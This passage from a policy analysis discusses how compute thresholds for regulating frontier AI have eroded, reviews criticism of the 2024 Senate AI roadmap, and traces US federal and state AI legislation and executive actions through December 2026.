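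Better algorithms are one cause. MIRI cited an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that rate had held from the signing of the executive order to December 2026, a developer could now match a 2023 model trained with 10^26 operations by using about 4 × 10^24, which is below even the EU line. The estimate is rough. The study behind it, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), put the halving time at 5 to 14 months, which would cut the compute needed over the same period by a factor of anywhere from about 6 to more than 170.

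MIRI concluded that the threshold should fall over time. Hooker preferred one that moves with the models being released, for example by covering a top percentile each year. These proposals would probably move the threshold in opposite directions, because the largest training runs have kept growing. MIRI's approach makes sense if the aim is to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, but it would cover more and more developers as that ability took less compute to achieve. Hooker's would keep the group small, but it could exempt a model that would have caused alarm three years earlier.

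Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, causes a different problem. The small model picks up much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek did this with its R1 reasoning model, using about 800,000 examples to improve several much smaller models. A threshold that counts only the small model's own training will miss most of the computation behind its abilities.

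Reasoning at run time has probably done the most to weaken the link between training compute and capability. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 model in September 2024, developers have trained models to work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. This uses computation after training, which none of the three 2023–2024 thresholds counted. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam with one attempt at each, and 93% when the company generated 1,000 attempts and used a scoring system to pick the best. The model's training compute was the same in both cases. By February 2025, LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) had concluded that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, which developers use to teach such reasoning) were undermining the EU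 threshold.

By 2026, training compute is a poor guide to what a particular model can do. It is probably still a fair guide to which companies are at the frontier, since those companies combine these techniques with very large training runs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying the rules to large AI developers rather than to particular models or uses. This would avoid arguments about whether a distilled model falls just under the compute threshold, but it could miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply.

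### Thresholds in December 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. By then, the Commerce Department had proposed regulations that kept the 10^26 figure but had not finished them. A separate export rule that month used the same figure to control the weights of closed models, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

California kept the number in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it, apply to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million, a cutoff meant to identify companies that can bear the cost.

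New York took longer to reach a similar result. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to AI Law Wiki, the original law also covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the original law identified covered developers by their compute spending, and that the amendments replaced this test with one based on $500 million in revenue. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version adopts some of California's key definitions.

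The original New York law also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. This is a sensible patch, though useful distillation can cost far less.

Both state laws face federal opposition. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. The EU kept its threshold at 10^25 when it amended other parts of the AI Act in 2026.

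As of December 2026, the federal government is not known to enforce any rule that places duties on developers because of their training compute. The closest federal equivalent to a frontier threshold is based on capability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the director of the National Security Agency to decide which systems are "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order contains no compute figure and expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

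This is fairly close to the capability-based approach the senators preferred, although it covers only cybersecurity and is formally voluntary. It is also hard to assess. The think tank IAPS observed that the order does not specify which factors will determine the threshold. The administration finalized the accompanying framework in August, but Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that it was still secret and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Officials could be using compute to choose which models to test without anyone outside the process knowing.

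The administration has also acted against particular models without relying on a numerical threshold. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, attributes the government's interest to Mythos's hacking abilities and argues that the voluntary framework now works like a licensing system.

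Compute matters in a newer export rule, but that rule controls access to hardware and does not decide which AI models need testing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since 19 November 2026 the government has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

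## The criticism that it put off binding rules

Some guests at the forums had asked for binding rules, and two made fairly detailed requests. Comparing these requests with the roadmap shows what the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group deferred.

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology and that published the March 2023 call for a pause. At the second forum, Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, asked Congress to require independent audits and a license before anyone deployed a highly capable general-purpose system. The developer would have to prove that the system was suitable for release. He argued that this would protect innovation too, because after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant the United States authorized no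 new nuclear plants for over 30 years. (Orders for reactors had been falling for several years before the accident, so it explains only part of the decline.)

At the eighth forum, Bourgon proposed a federal office with the power to license frontier AI development. In the meantime, he suggested requiring companies to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report the results to the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Congress could let the institute stop development if the results revealed a national security emergency. He thought the government should not rely on voluntary policies such as Anthropic's because they were too new and the financial incentives to keep building were too strong.

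Schumer seemed to agree that some rules had to be compulsory. At the end of that forum, he listed a few points he thought everyone could accept (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). One was that "we must create and enforce guardrails" against both short-term and long-term risks, to prevent a race to the bottom by unscrupulous companies.

| What Tegmark or Bourgon requested | What the senators wrote five months later |
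|---|---|
| A license for the most capable systems (both) | Nothing on licensing |
| Compulsory audits or tests for dangerous capabilities (both) | Committees should "develop an analytical framework" for when to require evaluation before deployment |
| Government power to stop a dangerous system (both) | Companies should not release systems that fail industry standards |
| Liability for developers (both) | Committees should "consider whether there is a need" for new or clearer standards |
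| A central federal authority for general-purpose AI (Tegmark) | Nothing on a new authority, though they supported money for the AI Safety Institute |

The senators were more definite on some other subjects, such as privacy, where they supported a comprehensive federal law. In the risk chapter, the only legislation they asked committees to develop was for research on managing risks. They probably could not agree on anything stronger.

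### Two different complaints

Critics agreed that the senators had produced too little after a year of work, but some worried mainly about future catastrophes and others about harm AI was already causing.

FLI belonged to the first group. The day after the release, *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap* (Tegmark, 2024) applauded the senators for recognizing the risks of AGI but asked for "more action as soon as possible". The Center for AI Policy, which also worked on catastrophic risk, was harsher. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (Center for AI Policy, 2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that Senate leaders had not drafted any legislation. His group had already published a model bill to create an office that would collect information about dangerous capabilities.

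The Future of Life Institute set out its criticism most fully in June 2024 in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap*, which warned that deferring to committees could delay substantive legislation "until it is too late for effective policy intervention" and that the November election could disrupt the Senate's priorities. The paper also noted that general-purpose models do not fit neatly within any committee's jurisdiction. This problem was one of the reasons the working group existed, and returning it to the committees did not solve it.

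FLI instead proposed a capability-based licensing system, in which a model would need an independent audit and a license if it crossed any one of several thresholds. Its example thresholds were 10^25 FLOP of training compute, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens of training data, or a set score on a test of capability or risk. FLI wanted to cover dangerous models that a compute threshold would miss and to make the rule harder to evade. However, its example figures would have covered too many models. Meta's small Llama 3 8B model would have needed a license because it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, even though it used less than a tenth of the listed compute.

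The second complaint came mostly from civil rights, consumer and labor groups. Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, thought the senators had identified the right issues, but he objected in the group's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act* that they had, with few exceptions, not endorsed specific solutions. The issues he cited included biased decisions in health care and housing, fraud against older people, and sexual deepfakes of girls.

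Miller and Hendrix (2024) collected similar reactions in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*. Janet Haven, a guest at the eighth forum, called the roadmap "a warmed-over white paper of suggestions". Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wrote that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic".

Kak and West's institute contributed to a "shadow report" that appeared five days after the roadmap. EPIC (2024), a privacy group, said that it and 52 other organizations and advocates were behind the report. The report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024), lists 206 sources of evidence on AI's harms and calls for enforceable law in eleven areas, including immigration, labor, privacy, competition and climate change, but not catastrophic risk from advanced models. The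 contributors argued that Congress did not need another year of consultation because much of this evidence was available before the first forum.

They also accused Schumer of serving the industry, reporting that 41% of forum participants had ties to technology companies and that he had received more than $780,000 in campaign contributions from the sector. This is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show that he meant to delay regulation. He later spent months trying to get AI bills through Congress, which suggests he wanted at least some laws.

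The two groups needed different legislation. Licensing frontier models might help keep someone from building a biological weapon, but it would do little for a tenant rejected by a faulty screening program, who would need a ban on biased screening. The case against further delay was stronger for present harms, because researchers had documented many of them for years and Congress could build on existing civil rights and consumer law. For catastrophic risk, the senators could fairly reply that the science of testing was immature.

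### The case for waiting

Schumer's main defense was that the group meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees' work, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say*. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that he also replied that the roadmap was never supposed to produce legislation itself, and that he hoped committees would send the Senate bipartisan bills it could pass by the end of the year.

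This is an accurate account of how the Senate works, but critics had some reason to expect more. The shadow report quotes Schumer's office as announcing in April 2023 that he would lead the effort to craft AI legislation. Public Citizen's *Five Leading Consumer, Workers’ Rights and Tech Groups Call for Comprehensive Guardrails* shows that, shortly before the roadmap came out, Public Citizen and four other organizations wrote to Schumer and Rounds about a "legislative package" they expected within days.

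Rumman Chowdhury, another forum guest, told Roll Call that the senators should have engaged more with specific harms but were unlikely to have advanced specific legislation in an election year.

Business groups were much happier. Victoria Espinel of BSA, a software trade association, welcomed the focus on innovation, and IBM's chief executive promised to help carry out the recommendations. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said many of them matched proposals the Chamber had long supported, though he wanted more on international strategy. Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that the senators had not called for a single federal AI regulator. Their approval shows that they did not expect the roadmap to burden them seriously, which was the critics' complaint.

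Some people thought early regulation was the greater danger. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), from a venture capitalist at the eighth forum, argued that large companies would use licensing to keep out startups, and that heavy regulation would inhibit open-source AI and help China catch up. The point about startups is reasonable, since a small company has less revenue to cover the cost of compliance. However, a rule limited to the largest training runs would exempt most startups. Casado's defense of open models was weaker. He wrote that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, but researchers still cannot fully explain how AI models reach their conclusions.

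Hodan Omaar, from a technology policy think tank, was less dismissive of the risks in her statement to the same forum. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Omaar (2023) compared fears of AI to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She thought it would have been wrong to halt physics research on that basis. Since experts disagreed about AGI and policymakers could not tell who was right, she proposed an institute that would develop tests for AGI, watch for its arrival and plan a response.

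The comparison has a serious weakness. Physicists could point out that cosmic rays had caused collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Nobody has an equally good argument that advanced AI is safe. Omaar's institute might still have been useful, but she wanted companies to participate voluntarily, so it could have missed a system whose developer chose not to.

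The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, praised the shift away from "preemptive regulation", meaning proposals such as mandatory licensing and a new agency. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, whose reaction Miller and Hendrix also printed, thought the senators had gone too far. He criticized their ideas about export controls and classified models as responses to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

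These are mostly arguments against licensing. They are weaker against Bourgon's interim proposal, which would have required companies to test their models as well as they could and report the results. Biden's executive order required such reports, and a law requiring them would also have remained in force after the order was revoked.

### The bills of 2024

The committees did some of what Schumer asked. The day the roadmap came out, the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session* (2024) records that on 31 July it approved ten more AI bills, including the CREATE AI Act by 19 votes to 7. That summer the Homeland Security Committee advanced, on a party-line vote, a bill on government purchases of AI, according to JD Supra (2024).

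The Future of AI Innovation Act, from Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, was the most relevant of the ten bills to advanced AI. It would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law and had it write voluntary standards. The newsletter Transformer reported that OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed it. Another bill, from the Republican John Thune, would have set transparency and accountability requirements for the highest-impact uses of AI. None of the ten would have required a license or a safety test before a frontier model was released.

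Mintz's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) judged the bills unlikely to pass because the committee had advanced them just before the August recess in an election year. Supporters hoped to attach them to legislation that Congress had to pass by December.

An attempt to include several AI measures in the year-end legislation also failed. Axios (2024) reported that Ted Cruz, who was about to become chair of the Commerce Committee, and a few other Republicans kept them out. Cruz saw the bills as an extension of Biden's approach to regulation, although the committee had already accepted several of his amendments to the Future of AI Innovation Act. Schumer said he had agreed with the Republican House speaker, Mike Johnson, to finish AI legislation that year, but that Senate Republicans walked away after winning the election.

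Congress did pass some AI provisions in its annual defense bill. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) describes them as the first, and probably the only, AI provisions that Congress passed in 2023 and 2024. Most of them promoted military use of AI. One resembled an idea in the roadmap. It required a Pentagon council to identify AI models that could threaten national security if an adversary obtained them, but placed no duty on the companies that made the models.

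All the unfinished bills expired when the new Congress began in January 2025. One of the ten, the Take It Down Act, became law when President Trump signed it in May 2025. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It is a binding rule on one of the present harms Weissman had listed.

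### Federal action in 2025 and 2026

In the next major vote, on 1 July 2025, senators voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had approved a ten-year version of the moratorium. The Senate vote left states free to regulate AI but created no federal rule.

That September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill, which has not become law, is close to Bourgon's interim proposal but has much stronger enforcement.

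The executive branch moved faster in 2026 but did not make testing compulsory. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, called the executive order of 2 June the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* that President Trump had postponed an earlier signing because he worried that a similar policy would weaken the country's technological lead. Tegmark called the order an important step but said "voluntary frameworks are not enough". In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the confidential rules for the reviews.

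On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI in general. The White House said in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Tegmark had requested independent audits, among other things, in 2023, but the accord is voluntary and does not require licenses.

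Members of Congress kept writing drafts. A bipartisan House proposal would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the proposal did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a stronger Senate draft in September. It would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care), let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws.

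By early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the roadmap, Congress had not enacted a binding rule for frontier models. FLI was right that legislation would be slow, but its stronger warning, that the delay would make effective regulation impossible, remains unproven. Congress could still pass something like the September draft, though it would now be regulating far more capable models.

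### How much the roadmap mattered

The roadmap probably had little to do with why Congress passed no frontier AI law. Republicans controlled the House throughout 2023 and 2024, and most bills needed 60 votes in the Senate. Cruz and his allies stopped a bill for voluntary standards that had support from both parties and from the largest AI companies. A licensing law would have faced much more resistance, even if the working group had drafted it.

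Industry influence is harder to judge. The number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 460 in 2023, according to figures Roll Call cited from OpenSecrets, which tracks lobbying. Lobbying may help explain why licensing never got into the roadmap, but it does not explain the failure of the Future of AI Innovation Act, which major companies wanted. Party politics explains that better. Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024) reported after the election that some Republicans thought the AI Safety Institute's remit was too broad, and their party could wait until it controlled the Senate.

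The working group's process may have done more harm to these modest bills. The senators took five months after the last forum to publish their recommendations, and the Commerce Committee postponed its meeting on the bills several times before July. An earlier start would have left more time before the election, while Republicans still had a reason to bargain. Schumer also decided what reached the Senate floor, so he was partly responsible for what happened to bills after the committees approved them.

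The roadmap is even less of an explanation for what happened after 2024, when Schumer was no longer majority leader and Republicans set the agenda in both chambers. The House and Senate drafts of 2026 both combined federal rules with limits on state laws, an idea that had already divided Republicans in 2025.
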